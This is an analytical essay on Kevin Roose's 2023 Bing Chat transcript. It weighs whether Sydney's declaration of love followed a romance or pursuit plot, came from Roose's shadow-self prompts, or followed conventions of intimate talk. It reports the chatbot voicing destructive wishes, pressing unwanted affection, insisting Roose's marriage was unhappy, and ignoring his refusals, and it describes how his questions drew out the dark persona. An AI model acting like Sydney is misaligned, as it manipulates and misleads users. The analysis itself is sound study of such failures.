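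When Roose asked Bing Chat for a secret in turn 43, the model likewise had to supply a plausible one for an AI. Its instructions contained one, the name Sydney, and a hidden love for a human is among the best-known secrets in stories about AI. The reply in turn 44 included both. The comparison is only an analogy, because the Anthropic researchers put words into the model's own reasoning while Roose only asked a question, and the two models are years apart. Still, it is the closest thing the love-story view has to a demonstration of how the declaration could have happened.

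Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The views they set out range from one on which the model has its own aims and only playacts the Assistant to one on which it is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant. Their theory is also narrower than the claim about Sydney. They argue that models voice characters, but a love story also needs events that happen in a certain order. A lovesick persona could keep declaring its love without any plot, which would look more like a habit of intimate talk than a story.

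### The romance novel, element by element

If Bing Chat was continuing a romance, the transcript should contain the elements of one. In *A Natural History of the Romance Novel* (2003), the literary scholar Pamela Regis defines a romance novel as the story of the courtship and betrothal of one or more heroines. She lists eight elements, which she says can come in any order.

| Element | What happens in a romance novel | Nearest match in the transcript |
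|---|---|---|
| Society | The reader sees the flawed world in which the lovers live | Two companies keep the chatbot under rules, and its trainers hide their names (turns 16 and 35) |
| Meeting | The lovers meet | The chatbot introduces itself (turns 1 and 2) |
| Barrier | Something keeps the lovers apart | The companies want it to be Bing (turn 45), and Roose is married (turn 53) |
| Attraction | The reader learns why the lovers belong together | Roose is the first person to have listened to it (turn 46) |
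| Declaration | The lovers declare their love for each other | Only the chatbot declares its love (turn 44) |
| Ritual death | The union seems impossible | Roose promises that he is not in love (turn 55) |
| Recognition | New knowledge removes the barrier | The chatbot says the marriage is unhappy, and Roose denies it (turns 53 and 54) |
| Betrothal | The lovers agree to marry | None |

The top half of the table seems to fit a love story better than the bottom half. Even there, the meeting is very weak evidence, because every conversation has one. The attraction and the declaration do match, but each is only half of what Regis describes, because her lovers come to want each other. Roose didn't return the chatbot's attraction and wanted to talk about movies.

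In a romance, recognition is the point where new information removes the barrier between the lovers. In Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, for example, Elinor Dashwood believes that the man she loves has married Lucy Steele, until he arrives and explains that Lucy has married his brother. The chatbot said that Roose and his spouse did not love each other and had just had a boring dinner. If true, this would have removed the barrier between Roose and Sydney. So the model produced the kind of information that a romance needs at this point, although Roose had told it the opposite.

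### Four beliefs about love

Another way to test the fit is to look for the beliefs that characters in love stories hold, whatever happens to them. In 1989 the researchers Susan Sprecher and Sandra Metts published the Romantic Beliefs Scale, a questionnaire that asks people whether they agree or disagree with 15 statements. The statements express four beliefs: that each person has only one true love, that love at first sight is possible, that the beloved and the relationship will be perfect, and that love can overcome any obstacle.

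All four appear in the transcript within about ten turns. In turn 46 Sydney told Roose that he was the only person who had ever understood it, and in turn 47 that he was the only one it loved. The romance developed in a single evening. When Roose objected in turn 51 that Sydney did not know his name, it answered that it knew his soul, which is a fair statement of love at first sight.

The chatbot's reply in turn 48, after Roose had called the situation weird, is an example of the belief in perfection. Becca Young takes the title of *We’re Similar. We’re Compatible. We’re Perfect* from it. She also quotes the reply in turn 53, in which the chatbot treated Roose's marriage as an obstacle that love had overcome. It wrote "You're married, but you love me", and then that he was married but wanted it, and married but needed it.

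Young attributes this to the text the model was trained on. In all the stories, she writes, man loves woman, or at least uses or earns her, and they end up as lifelong partners. "Boy meets girl" can stand for a whole plot because everybody knows what comes next. In her account, Sydney had met Roose, so the rest of the plot had to follow, and his refusals contradicted everything the model had learned.

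This match is closer than the one with the novel, but it is weaker evidence that the model was continuing a story. Sprecher and Metts wrote their statements for ordinary people, many of whom agree with them. The same beliefs appear in pop songs, wedding speeches and Valentine cards. They also have no set order, unlike the events of a plot. A model that had learned how people talk about love would express all four whether or not it was telling a story.

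### Forbidden love

Forbidden love is a more demanding pattern, because something has to forbid it. The transcript offers captivity, a hidden name and a spouse.

The theme of captivity appears first, in turn 16, when the chatbot wrote that its shadow self was tired of its rules and of the Bing team's control. Skepchick's *What's Actually Scary About Bing's Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes fun of people who found this frightening, since Roose had explicitly asked for something of the sort. The difficulty for the love-story view is that the shadow self wanted to be free, powerful and creative, and to destroy things, but did not long for anyone. The chatbot did not say it was in love until 28 turns later.

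The chatbot connected its conflict with OpenAI and Microsoft to its love for Roose only in turn 45, when it said the companies wanted it to be Bing but it wanted to be Sydney and to be with Roose. In that reply the companies play the part of the disapproving family in an old romance, but the chatbot rarely mentioned them afterward. In the 2014 film *Ex Machina*, a robot whose maker keeps her locked in his house wins a visitor's affection and uses it to escape. After Sydney declared its love, it asked Roose to love it back but not to set it free, even though he had said in turn 16 that maybe he could help.

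The hidden name fits a love story better. Sydney revealed its name and its love in the same reply, and treated the name as something dangerous to share. Pringle's article includes Sydney's claim that it had told nobody else the name. In a story, a lover who reveals their true name shows trust and takes a risk. The plot of Richard Wagner's opera *Lohengrin* depends on a knight marrying a woman on condition that she never asks who he is.

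Microsoft's rules told the chatbot to keep its code name secret, so the secrecy did not have to come from any story. The name was also already public, since Simon Willison (2023) had posted the leaked rule on 9 February, five days before the conversation. The love-story view can still explain why the chatbot spent a whole reply building up to the name when it could have mentioned it in passing.

The spouse is the most familiar obstacle of all, and arrives last.

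### The late marriage, the refusals and the missing ending

Nine turns after the declaration, Roose mentioned that he was married. Until then the chatbot had not brought up whether he was single. This counts against the idea that it was telling a story of adultery from the start. Popular accounts tend to put the declaration and the marriage in one sentence, which makes the plot look more deliberate than it was.

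The love-story view in general is compatible with this. Regis allows the barrier to come after the declaration, and a model that writes one token after another doesn't need a plan. It can continue a love story with whatever the last message contained, as a novelist might who starts without an outline. When Roose brought up his marriage, the model made his spouse into a rival within a single reply. On this weaker version of the view, the model was continuing a love story but making up its course as it went along, partly from what Roose supplied.

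Roose's refusals may help to explain why the chatbot got worse, though they can seem out of place in a romance, where the beloved is supposed to come round. In an ordinary conversation, "i'm married!" means no, but in a love story it is often an obstacle that the characters overcome. If the model was predicting what comes next in a love story, each of Roose's attempts to end the subject gave it another obstacle, first the marriage and then the Valentine's dinner.

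In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet refuses proposals from two men. Mr Darcy goes away, and by the time he proposes again she has changed her mind. Mr Collins, in a scene Austen wrote as comedy, immediately tells her that she cannot be serious, because elegant women usually refuse at first. In turn 55, Sydney responded to Roose as Mr Collins does, by assuring him that he was in love with it after all. A model trained on such books has learned from examples of both kinds of suitor.

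The missing ending is harder to explain. Lovers in stories marry, part or die, but Roose's conversation ended with a plea for love like several earlier ones, only quieter. Roine and colleagues regard this as normal for chatbots. In one of their cases, Brooks never celebrated his breakthrough and nobody exposed the conspiracy against him. They write that in all of their cases, a plot can end only when the conversation ends. That is plausible, since a chatbot's reply nearly always has to leave room for another message. But a masterplot includes an expected course of events, and here the course stops about halfway every time, leaving only a situation with two roles, a machine that loves and a human whom it loves.

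The best-known stories about that situation also differ in how it unfolds. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man and his operating system fall in love with each other. Late in the film he asks whether she loves anyone else, and she says she is in love with 641 others. Roose asked Bing Chat nearly the same question in turn 47 and got the opposite answer. In *Ex Machina*, the machine's affection is a means of escape. Young mentions a short story by B. J. Novak, "Sophia", in which a sex robot falls in love with her owner and cries. A reader who expected the model to follow a story about a machine in love would not have known which one.

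### Unwanted pursuit

In another kind of story, one person declares love, the other refuses, and the first will not accept the refusal. Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023) quotes Roose's description of how Sydney changed over the last hour, "from love-struck flirt to obsessive" stalker. Young groups Sydney with the mistress in *Fatal Attraction*, the 1987 thriller in which a married man has an affair and the woman will not let him end it. In her view, stories usually go this way when a machine that men have built to please them turns out to want something back. She counts 86 uses of "I want" in Sydney's side of the conversation.

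From about turn 47 onwards, a pursuit story fits the conversation better than a romance does. Refusals are part of such a story, and so is Bing's claim to know Roose's feelings better than he did, which became stronger each time he denied it. In these stories, the spouse becomes an enemy as soon as the pursuer learns that the spouse exists. A pursuit can also go on indefinitely, so the missing ending matters less.

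Parts of the stalker story fit the conversation badly. A stalker turns up uninvited, but Bing Chat could only reply, and each of its 61 replies followed a message from Roose. In turn 55, it claimed that his inability to stop talking to it proved he loved it. The pursuit also did not escalate in the usual way. Bing Chat had been angry with Roose and told him to leave it alone during a quarrel in turns 27 and 28, before there was any talk of love. After Roose rejected it, it was insistent but did not threaten him, and it helped him when he changed the subject to gardening tools.

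Romance and pursuit are also probably not separate plots. For a study published in 2015, the communication researcher Julia Lippman had women watch films that treated persistent pursuit as either romantic, such as *There's Something About Mary*, or frightening, such as *Sleeping with the Enemy*. Those who saw the romantic kind accepted common myths about stalking more readily than those who saw the frightening kind. Lippman was studying the effect on viewers, but she could make the comparison only because film-makers present much the same conduct in both ways. Whether a suitor who ignores a refusal seems romantic or frightening depends a good deal on whether the other person turns out to love him.

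Sydney's lines, such as "I just want to love you and be loved by you", could also come from either sort of film. They read as pursuit because Roose refused. If he had written in turn 45 that he loved Sydney too, the replies up to that point would read as the opening of a romance. The better fit of the pursuit plot therefore reflects Roose's choices as much as the model's, and is weak evidence that the model had switched templates.

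### Whether the categories would fit anything

A sceptic could object that some matches are inevitable when there are eight elements, four beliefs and three kinds of obstacle to choose from, and several thousand words of emotional conversation to search. The quarrel in turns 27 to 30 provides a test of this objection, because it was about whether to go on discussing the shadow self and involved no romance.

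The disagreement about Jung fits Regis's list rather well. The barrier is Roose's insistence on the topic, and the crisis comes in turn 28, when everything seems lost. The recognition comes when Roose and Bing learn that neither has chatted like this before, and the union comes at the end, when they make friends. The love affair has no crisis, recognition or union in a proper form. Because the list fits the disagreement better than it fits the declaration of love, it is not much good for detecting love stories.

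The objection does not rule out everything, because some of the categories are narrower. The novelist Mary Gaitskill read Roose's transcript and thought Sydney sounded like a child who wanted to come out and play rather than a lover. She could see nothing in the conversation that would trigger "I love you". She then had a long talk with Bing Chat herself, in which she told it about her dreams, the death of her mother and her feeling that the wind is divine breath. The chatbot thanked her for her honesty and called her description "very beautiful and poetic". When she said she wished she could see the chatbot, it replied that it would take whatever form she imagined.

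Gaitskill's conversation was long and intimate, and parts of it would count as attraction on Regis's list. But the chatbot did not declare its love for her or give itself another name. Microsoft had restricted the chatbot by then, so her conversation can't tell us what caused Roose's. It does show that a conversation can be personal, warm and even a little flirtatious without a declaration of love, a secret identity or a rival, which are the features that make Roose's conversation most like a love story.

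They all concern who the characters are and how they relate to each other. There is much less evidence for an order of events. It is mainly turns 42 to 44, where liking led to a secret and the secret to a confession, and the reply in turn 53, which made a spouse into an obstacle. Roose contributed to each of these.

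## The view that the reporter supplied the story

Some readers thought that Roose had contributed nearly all of the story. On this view, Bing Chat started with no story and built on whatever was in his last message. Because he had brought up a dark hidden self, vulnerability and secrets, it produced a character made out of them. Sean McGregor argued patiently for a version of this view, as did Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics, in an angrier tone, and Roose accepted about half of it.

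### Premises and extensions

McGregor compares the conversation to a scene in improvised comedy, much as Roine and colleagues later did with chatbots in general. Improvisers follow a rule they call "Yes. And...", which means accepting a partner's premise and adding to it. If one actor says the two of them are stuck in a lift, the other might say she can smell smoke. McGregor thinks chatbots do exactly this, with the preceding text as the premise.

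In McGregor's account, Microsoft's hidden instructions set the scene before Roose typed anything. He compares them to Party Quirks, a game in which guests arrive with secret oddities and the host has to guess them. Roose is the host, and Bing is the guest, a cheerful search assistant with a code name it must not reveal. McGregor writes that "things start going off the rails" when Roose brings up Jung in turn 15.

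To explain why, McGregor uses an early result about language models. A model represents words as lists of numbers, so a program can add and subtract them, and the results sometimes make sense. In his example, Paris minus French plus English gives London. By the same logic, adding a dark hidden personality to a chatbot should give a resentful chatbot. These sums are only illustrations, and he ran none on Bing's model, but the reply in turn 16 does read like the result of one such sum. The shadow self's complaints are those of a prisoner, with details from a search product. It is tired of being "stuck in this chatbox", and the first things it wants to see are images and videos, which, according to the hidden instructions, the chatbox doesn't support.

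After that, in McGregor's account, the model was working from three conflicting kinds of text. Microsoft had asked for a helpful and positive character, Roose asked for a dark one, and the safety filter inserted stock refusals. McGregor presumes that these refusals entered the model's context as if the chatbot had written them, so the model continued as a character who had just refused. This fits turns 22 and 23, where the chatbot would not bring back the list it had lost. The refusal became less prominent with each new message from Roose, and in turn 24 he got his list. McGregor concludes that Microsoft created Sydney and Roose "made it Sydney noir".

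McGregor does not blame Roose for this. He calls the messages innocent enough and wants people to hold the company that runs a chatbot responsible for its output.

McGregor also says that every reply after the first few can be explained by the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech on the internet. That is almost true by definition, because a language model has little else to base its replies on. It would be just as true if Sydney had said it hated Roose. To show that Roose supplied the love story, McGregor would have to identify the messages that did so. He does this for the dark wishes, but for the declaration of love he says only that such conversations are common on the internet and that the earlier turns had primed Sydney to get stuck in one.

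### The mirror

Pirate Wires published its critique the week after the transcript appeared. It argued that Roose was "making scary faces in a mirror, and talking to himself" rather than talking to a chatbot. One piece of evidence is the list of destructive acts in turn 24, which includes fake news and offensive messages. Journalists in particular fear these from AI, so the list looks like something a journalist would get back. Another is turn 37, where Roose said that the chatbot's creators were probably scared of it. Pirate Wires asked who "they" were, since the chatbot might have invented them. This is a good question, because Alice, Bob and Carol were almost certainly made up and Roose's remark gave them a motive.

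The Pirate Wires critique is wrong about how the chatbot worked. It describes the replies as summaries of search results, so that when Roose asked the chatbot what stressed it out, the chatbot was "googling itself". Bing Chat did run searches, but its reply about stress has a more direct source in Microsoft's hidden rules. The reply complains about harmful requests and manipulation, and one of the rules covers users who request harmful content or try to manipulate Sydney, "such as testing, acting". So some of what Pirate Wires took for a reflection of Roose came from Microsoft.

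Its clearest example of mirroring has the order reversed. In turn 36 Roose wrote, "i don't think that's fair!", and the chatbot answered that it didn't think so either. But as Pirate Wires mentions, the chatbot had raised the question of fairness at the end of its previous reply, so Roose was the first to repeat the other's words.

The idea that the chatbot mirrored Roose also fails to explain its declaration of love. Roose had not said anything loving for it to reflect, and when he later described his marriage as happy, it contradicted him and called the marriage unhappy. Pirate Wires says that Roose "somehow triggers" the declaration and wonders, probably as a joke, whether Bing had a safety feature for comforting depressed users. The leaked rules contain nothing resembling such a feature.

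Much of the article concerns Roose's honesty. It says he wanted a terrifying story about an evil robot and never explained how a language model works, either in his Twitter thread or with the transcript. His column, published the same day, did explain that such models guess at which answer might be appropriate. His motives also matter less than the article assumes, because a reporter with different motives could have typed the same 61 messages and given the model the same text to continue.

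### What the shadow-self question takes for granted

The wording of Roose's questions strengthens the case against him. Someone who asks "What is your sister like?" assumes that the other person has a sister. Linguists call this a presupposition. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that, unless somebody objects, a presupposition usually becomes part of what both speakers accept. This resembles the improvisers' rule, except that nobody has to state the premise.

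"What is your shadow self like?" works in the same way. Roose also made it harder to object by saying that "everyone has one".

The chatbot did object at first. PopMatters' *What Lurks in AI's Shadow* (2023) emphasises that Roose insisted even after the chatbot said it didn't think it had human emotions or impulses. Pirate Wires quotes the same lines and treats them as a humiliating defeat for him. Both leave out the rest of the reply. The chatbot went on to say that maybe it did have a shadow self, suggested what that self might contain, and asked Roose what he thought, a question he was answering when he encouraged it in turn 16.

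Most of what the chatbot suggested came from topics that Roose had raised. He had asked which new ability it would like, which rules it wished it could change and what stressed it out. Roose repeated two of the suggestions back to it, about images and rules, and the chatbot expanded them into a monologue in its next reply.

In turn 16, Roose also asked the chatbot to tell him "what it's like in there" and to be "as unfiltered as possible". A reply that disclosed nothing would not have done what he asked, and the word "unfiltered" implied that the chatbot had held something back in its earlier replies.

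In turn 17, the chatbot had just warned Roose that the monologue was "not the real me". He replied that he especially liked how honest and vulnerable it was being, and told it to keep doing that. Presumably, then, the polite assistant was less honest. His praise stayed in the context as evidence of what he welcomed, though it did not retrain the model, because a model's internal numbers stay fixed during a conversation. The chatbot thanked him for liking "my honesty and vulnerability", adopting his description in place of its own.

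Jung called the face that people show to others the persona, after the Latin word for an actor's mask, and the chatbot's summary in turn 15 included the term. If the helpful search assistant was the persona, Jung's theory also suggests something truer underneath. PopMatters objects that a program without an unconscious has nothing to repress. That is a good reason not to believe the monologue, but a model could still write one without having an unconscious.

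The best example of a presupposition shaping the chatbot's reply comes later, in turn 26. The filter had just removed the reply about the shadow self's ultimate fantasy, and Roose asked, "why did you stop answering?" As far as anyone outside Microsoft can tell, the chatbot had not stopped; a separate program had deleted its answer. But the question implied that it had stopped for a reason, and the chatbot gave one, saying that it had felt uncomfortable and as if it were betraying its real self. When Roose pressed on, this discomfort turned into the quarrel, which ended with the two of them agreeing to be friends.

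### From the shadow self to the secret

The confession in turn 44 follows the pattern these questions had set up. The chatbot says that it is not Bing, describes what Bing is supposed to be, and then says who it is instead. Both descriptions come largely from Microsoft's instructions. In one rule, Microsoft told the chatbot to make its replies informative, visual, logical and actionable, and in the next, to make them positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging. In the confession, the chatbot applies the first four adjectives to Bing and the second four to Sydney, with "creative" in place of "positive".

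Microsoft wrote both rules for one character, but the model split that character into a mask and the person behind it. The shadow-self questions suggest such a split, while nothing in the rules does. This is the best evidence that the questions still influenced the chatbot in turn 44, although any story about a secret identity would need a similar split.

The chatbot also reversed which self was real. In turns 16 and 26, the "real" self was the well-behaved one and the shadow was an experiment. By turn 45, when the chatbot said that OpenAI and Microsoft "don't know who I really am", Bing had become the pretence. Roose's praise for its honesty had suggested this reversal 28 turns earlier.

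The contents of the shadow self do not reappear at turn 44. Sydney doesn't ask to break its rules or destroy anything there, and describes itself as a system that can give Roose entertaining replies. The shadow self did not introduce the theme of love either. The summary of Jung listed lust among the emotions that people repress, along with anger, fear and greed, but the chatbot never developed that idea.

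Roose's questions therefore prompted the dark wishes directly and the confession at most indirectly. In turn 21 he asked for a destructive act, and the chatbot began listing some in the same turn. His request is enough to explain the list without a theory of personas. The indirect cue was the expectation, built up over several turns, that a good reply would reveal something behind the official character. Such an expectation makes a confession more likely but doesn't determine what the chatbot will confess. It could have said that it was afraid of being switched off, or that it had been lying to Roose all evening.

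Roose directly prompted the chatbot for a secret in turn 43, when he asked for "something you've never told anyone". The code name did not fit that description well, because Roose already knew it. This may have left room for a second secret that he had not guessed. That is speculation, but it would explain why the chatbot did not stop at the name.

### Who introduced what

The table lists the main elements of the story, who first brought each into the conversation, and what the other side did with it.

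| Element | Who introduced it | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|
| The name Sydney | Microsoft, in the hidden instructions; Roose raised it (turn 3) | The chatbot asked how he knew, and later confessed it as a secret (turn 44) |
| Friendship and partnership | Bing Chat (turn 14) | Roose moved on to Jung, but later appealed to friendship himself (turns 27 and 30) |
| The shadow self | Roose (turn 15) | The chatbot doubted that it had one, then spoke as one (turn 16) |
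| Being unfiltered | Roose (turn 16) | The chatbot agreed to try |
| How Roose feels about the chatbot | Bing Chat (turn 16) | Roose said he felt good about it (turn 17) |
| Vulnerability as the key to relationships | Roose (turn 28) | The chatbot said it was the key to trust, which he was breaking |
| Whether the trainers' secrecy is fair | Bing Chat (turn 35) | Roose said it was unfair (turn 36) |
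| The creators' fear of betrayal | Roose (turn 37) | The chatbot agreed, and added that they did not love it enough |
| Whether Roose trusts and likes the chatbot | Bing Chat (turn 41, perhaps 24) | Roose said he did (turn 42) |
| The offer of a secret | Bing Chat (turn 42) | Roose accepted (turn 43) |
| A secret it has told nobody | Roose (turn 43) | The chatbot spent a whole reply building up to it |
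| Love for Roose | Bing Chat (turn 44) | Roose asked for the reason (turn 46) |
| The marriage | Roose (turn 53) | The chatbot said it was unhappy |
| The Valentine's Day dinner | Roose (turn 54) | The chatbot said it was boring |

The topics each side introduced are more informative than the number of rows, since anyone could split or merge the rows. Before the declaration, Roose mostly brought up what the chatbot might be hiding or what others had done to it, while the chatbot mostly brought up its relationship with him: whether they were friends, how he felt about it, and whether he liked it. Roose used the word "love" only once in his first 45 messages, when he said he would love to see the Northern Lights.

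The view that Roose supplied the story therefore fails on its most important element, the affection. The chatbot introduced that itself, starting in turn 14, before Roose mentioned Jung. Roose did supply the idea of a hidden self, an interest in disclosure and, much later, a rival.

A list of first mentions can be unfair to the chatbot, though, because an element also needs somebody to keep it going. When the chatbot offered to be Roose's "friend and partner and ally", he asked about the shadow self and the offer lapsed for a while. In turns 42 to 45 he instead went along with the chatbot four times in a row. He said he trusted and liked it, accepted its offer of a secret, asked to hear the secret, and then wrote "i believe you!" McGregor applies the rule "Yes. And..." only to the machine, but both actors in an improvised scene follow it. In these turns Roose accepted what the chatbot offered,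 and the chatbot added most of the new material.

Roose's answers even followed the chatbot's wording. It had asked whether he believed it, trusted it and liked it. In turn 42 he said he trusted and liked it, and in turn 45, after it asked again, he said he believed it.

It is easier to tell who supplied the marriage. Roose brought it up as a reason to stop, and the chatbot could not have attacked the dinner if he hadn't mentioned it. Like an improviser building on a partner's line, the chatbot accepted that there was a spouse and that there had been a dinner, but changed what they meant. The claim that the marriage was unhappy came from the chatbot, not from Roose.

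### Nineteen turns

Roose used the phrase "shadow self" in seven messages, the last in turn 25. The chatbot said in turn 26 that it did not want to talk about its shadow self any more, and neither used the phrase again. The declaration came 19 turns after Roose last used it. In between, he and the chatbot argued, reconciled and talked about employees.

McGregor's own reasoning suggests that the influence of the shadow self should have faded over that stretch. He argues that the filter's refusals became less prominent as messages piled up after them, and the same ought to apply to Roose's questions about Jung. He adds that the system had probably begun to drop text because the conversation was so long. If it dropped the oldest text first, the question in turn 15 would have gone before any later text. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the system had dropped it by turn 44.

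The chatbot's cheerful turns also count against the idea that Roose's prompts had a lasting effect. Four turns of small talk were enough to change its tone. When asked about its trainers, it told Roose about a birthday cake made with salt, and nothing in that story sounds like a shadow self.

The first of two replies to this is that Roose raised the idea again without using the phrase. In turn 38 he asked what the chatbot could do without its "arbitrary restrictions" that it was "currently not able to show me". This repeats the shadow-self question without mentioning Jung, since it also assumes a hidden capacity and rules that conceal it, and invites the chatbot to reveal it. Roose asked this only six turns before the confession, so the gap of 19 turns is correct only for the phrase. The chatbot was probably drawing on this exchange when it complained in turn 45 that the companies did not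 know what it really could do.

The other reply is that each episode led to the next. The questions about the shadow self caused the quarrel, the quarrel caused the apologies, and the apologies led to Roose's "can we be friends?" Without the quarrel, the two might never have discussed their friendship. This is true, but every turn in a conversation depends on the turns before it, so by the same reasoning the exchange about the Northern Lights also caused the declaration. The reply is therefore a weak argument for giving the shadow self a special role in the romance.

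### "Out of nowhere"

Roose never denied that he had provoked the chatbot. He told Derek Thompson, host of the podcast *Plain English*, that he had seen screenshots of other people testing what the chatbot would say and wanted to test its boundaries too. After the chatbot's first monologue about the shadow self, he thought they were heading into "very interesting and weird territory". In his column, Roose wrote that he had "pushed Bing's A.I. out of its comfort zone". One of his two guesses about the cause of its behavior was that his questions about dark fantasies had created a context in which an unhinged reply was more likely.

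Roose wrote in the column, and again in the introduction to the transcript, that the chatbot's declaration of love came "out of nowhere". He had first used the phrase in turn 49 of the conversation, when he accused the chatbot of love-bombing him.

Roose's later accounts treat the chatbot's dark desires and its declaration of love separately. In March 2023 he told Rufus Griscom, host of *The Next Big Idea* podcast, that there were some satisfying answers to why the chatbot had been so creepy. One was that he had asked about its shadow self "for goodness sake". He was less satisfied that Microsoft could not say why the whole thing had happened. A year after his conversation with the chatbot, Roose wrote that it revealed dark desires "in response to questions" about its shadow self. He wrote that it "eventually" declared its love, but gave no such cause for the declaration.

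Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had confessed its love, but he said that the further a user tries to "tease it down a hallucinatory path", the further a model gets from reality. This explanation gives the user a role in what the model says, but it would apply equally to a confession of hatred.

The first half of Roose's account, that he pushed the chatbot, is right, though it may understate his influence. His pushing explains the dark wishes almost completely. But the account leaves out how his praise and questions led the chatbot, within that one conversation, to treat its official character as a disguise.

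"Out of nowhere" is about half right. Roose did not ask for love, hint at it or pretend to feel it, and liking someone is very different from being in love with them. But the declaration followed three exchanges in which he and Bing said they liked each other and prepared for an intimate secret. In his column, Roose writes that Bing wanted to tell him a secret. He doesn't mention that he had just said he trusted and liked the chatbot, or that he had specified a secret it had never told anyone. In the Griscom interview, he shortened the scene further, to Bing announcing that it had a secret and Roose asking what it was. Both accounts are correct that the chatbot offered the secret, but they make the moment seem more abrupt than it was. Anyone could check them against the transcript, which the Times published in full.

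He also wrote that Sydney returned to the subject "no matter how hard I tried" to deflect it. The transcript largely supports this, especially in turns 52 and 56, when he plainly asked for another topic and did not get one. But he first tried to change the subject in turn 50, six turns after the declaration, and in turn 51 he brought up the love again himself by calling the chatbot lovestruck. Of his 14 messages from turn 45 to turn 58, eight were about the love or his marriage, and five proposed or pursued another subject. He asked why the chatbot loved him and whether it loved many people, which were good questions for a reporter but also invitations to say more.

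Roose admits that he could have closed the browser window or started a new conversation, and that he stayed because he wanted to see whether Sydney could go back to being a search engine. Sydney could, and it helped him with the rake, but he writes in his column that it "still wouldn't drop its previous quest" afterward. He does not mention in the column his invitation in turn 61.

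## The view that it followed the habits of intimate talk, not a plot

The MIT researchers Graham Jones (anthropology), Shai Satran (science and technology studies) and Arvind Satyanarayan (computer science) call the declaration "aptly introduced" because the chatbot prepared for it much as a person would, though Roose thought it came out of nowhere. The researchers use the transcript to show what linguistic anthropology, the study of language as part of social life, could add to research on language models. Their tools describe exchanges of a few lines, such as an apology and the reply to it.

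### The answer a remark expects

Many remarks come in pairs. A greeting calls for a greeting, and a question calls for an answer. Where several replies are possible, speakers usually treat one as the expected reply, whatever they privately want, and conversation analysts call it the preferred response. Someone who dreads a dinner party still finds it easier to accept the invitation than to refuse, and if she refuses, she will probably hesitate, thank the host and give an excuse.

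The usual reply to "I love you" is "I love you too", and few remarks make any other answer so awkward. In turn 42 the chatbot gave a milder version of this reply when Roose said he trusted and liked it: "I trust you and I like you too!" Two turns later it said it was in love with him. Roose answered one of its questions with "i believe you!" and asked why it was pretending to be Bing, but he did not respond to the declaration of love.

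When Roose did respond to Bing's declaration of love, in turn 48, he refused it the way people usually refuse things. He began with something he could agree to, that he liked Bing "as a chatbot", then warned that he had to be honest, and only then called the situation weird.

The same convention affected Roose for longer than he may have noticed. Although he had come to ask the questions, he began each of his eight messages from turn 42 to turn 49 by answering one that the chatbot had asked at the end of its previous reply. Earlier in the evening he had left many such questions unanswered. He stopped answering them first in turn 50, when he announced that he was changing the subject.

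### Repair and the quarrel

Repair is how speakers deal with trouble in a conversation. Someone who says "See you Tuesday, sorry, Thursday" has repaired her own sentence. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle repair, divides it into the source of the trouble, the move that points it out and the move that completes the repair. The trouble can be anything the speakers treat as a problem, even if it isn't an error, and they generally prefer that whoever caused it fix it.

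Jones and colleagues apply this to the chatbot's deleted answers. The chatbot listed destructive acts, then the list disappeared and a bland sentence replaced it, much as a guest might break off a tasteless joke and say "never mind". Courtesy requires the other guests to drop the subject, but Roose asked to see the deleted answer.

After that, the chatbot's requests to drop the subject became steadily blunter, from a polite question in turn 23 to an order to go away in turn 28. A person whose friend kept raising an unwelcome subject might get angry in about the same steps, so this explanation of the quarrel does not require a shadow self.

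The deletions are an awkward example of repair because a separate filter seems to have made them. But the chatbot defended them as its own decisions, so the conversation continued as if it had reconsidered its answers.

### Permission to tell a secret

People often ask a preliminary question before they say something risky. "Are you doing anything tonight?" usually comes before an invitation, and if the friend says she is working, the speaker can drop the invitation before she has to refuse it. This kind of exchange is called a pre-sequence. Jones and colleagues find one in turn 42, where the chatbot asked whether it could tell Roose a secret. The chatbot was asking permission to change the subject, and by saying yes Roose agreed to listen.

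Roose agreed again in turn 44, in only four words, "yes! please tell me". Getting the dark wishes out of the chatbot had taken much more effort. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates how complex his messages were at each point in the conversation, and finds spikes where he introduced the shadow self, where he asked the chatbot to adopt it and where he encouraged the chatbot to imagine destructive acts. If Jones and colleagues are right, he could be brief in turn 44 because, by convention, once someone has agreed to hear a secret, the other person is supposed to tell it.

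A pre-sequence leaves the content open, though. It explains why the declaration was well placed, but not why the secret was love.

### One-sided confidences

Jones and colleagues point to an imbalance between the speakers. Friends who confide in each other usually take turns, but Roose kept asking the chatbot for intimacy while withholding his own. A confession of love met his request, since it is about as intimate as a disclosure can be. It also pressed him to reciprocate, because the expected answer is a confession in return.

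The transcript supports the first half of this well. Roose answered some of the chatbot's questions, but mostly those about the chatbot itself, such as how he felt about it and whether its trainers were being fair. By turn 44, he had told it little about himself except that he had never seen the Northern Lights and had never chatted with it like this before.

In turn 42 the chatbot returned to the questions it had put off in turn 19. It asked, "Can I ask you a question?" and also offered to tell Roose a secret. Roose chose the secret over the question, which would have required him to talk about himself.

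Roose later used the imbalance as an argument, objecting in turn 47 that the chatbot barely knew him. Its main reasons for loving him are consistent with that, since they describe how he listened when it confided in him, as a good interviewer does for work.

One difficulty with this view is that in interviews and medical appointments, only one person is expected to talk about themselves. The imbalance is bad manners only between friends. Roose did make the conversation one between friends by appealing to friendship in turn 27 and asking for it in turn 30, but for the first part of the evening he was a user asking a search engine about itself.

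People also tend to like each other less when their conversation is one-sided. In a 2013 experiment by Susan Sprecher and colleagues, strangers who took turns asking and answering personal questions liked each other more than pairs in which one only asked and the other only answered. The imbalance therefore explains the pressure in Sydney's replies better than it explains the love.

Gaitskill, who did confide in the chatbot, received no declaration of love. Jones and colleagues' account would predict this, but Microsoft's restrictions could explain it just as well.

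The chatbot kept pressing Roose, ending all fifteen replies from turn 44 to turn 58 by asking whether he liked it. None of these replies asked whether he loved it, although he had already said in turn 42 that he liked it. The question dated from before the declaration, and the chatbot never updated it. This fits a program stuck in a loop better than a suitor who wanted his love returned, who would probably have changed the question.

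### Repeating a sentence to reverse it

Repetition has a place in intimate talk too. Two people who love each other keep saying "I love you" after they both know it. Jones and colleagues read much of the conversation after the confession as lovers' talk of this kind. They pay particular attention to contrastive parallelism, in which one speaker reuses the structure of the other's sentence (the frame) and changes a crucial part (the focus).

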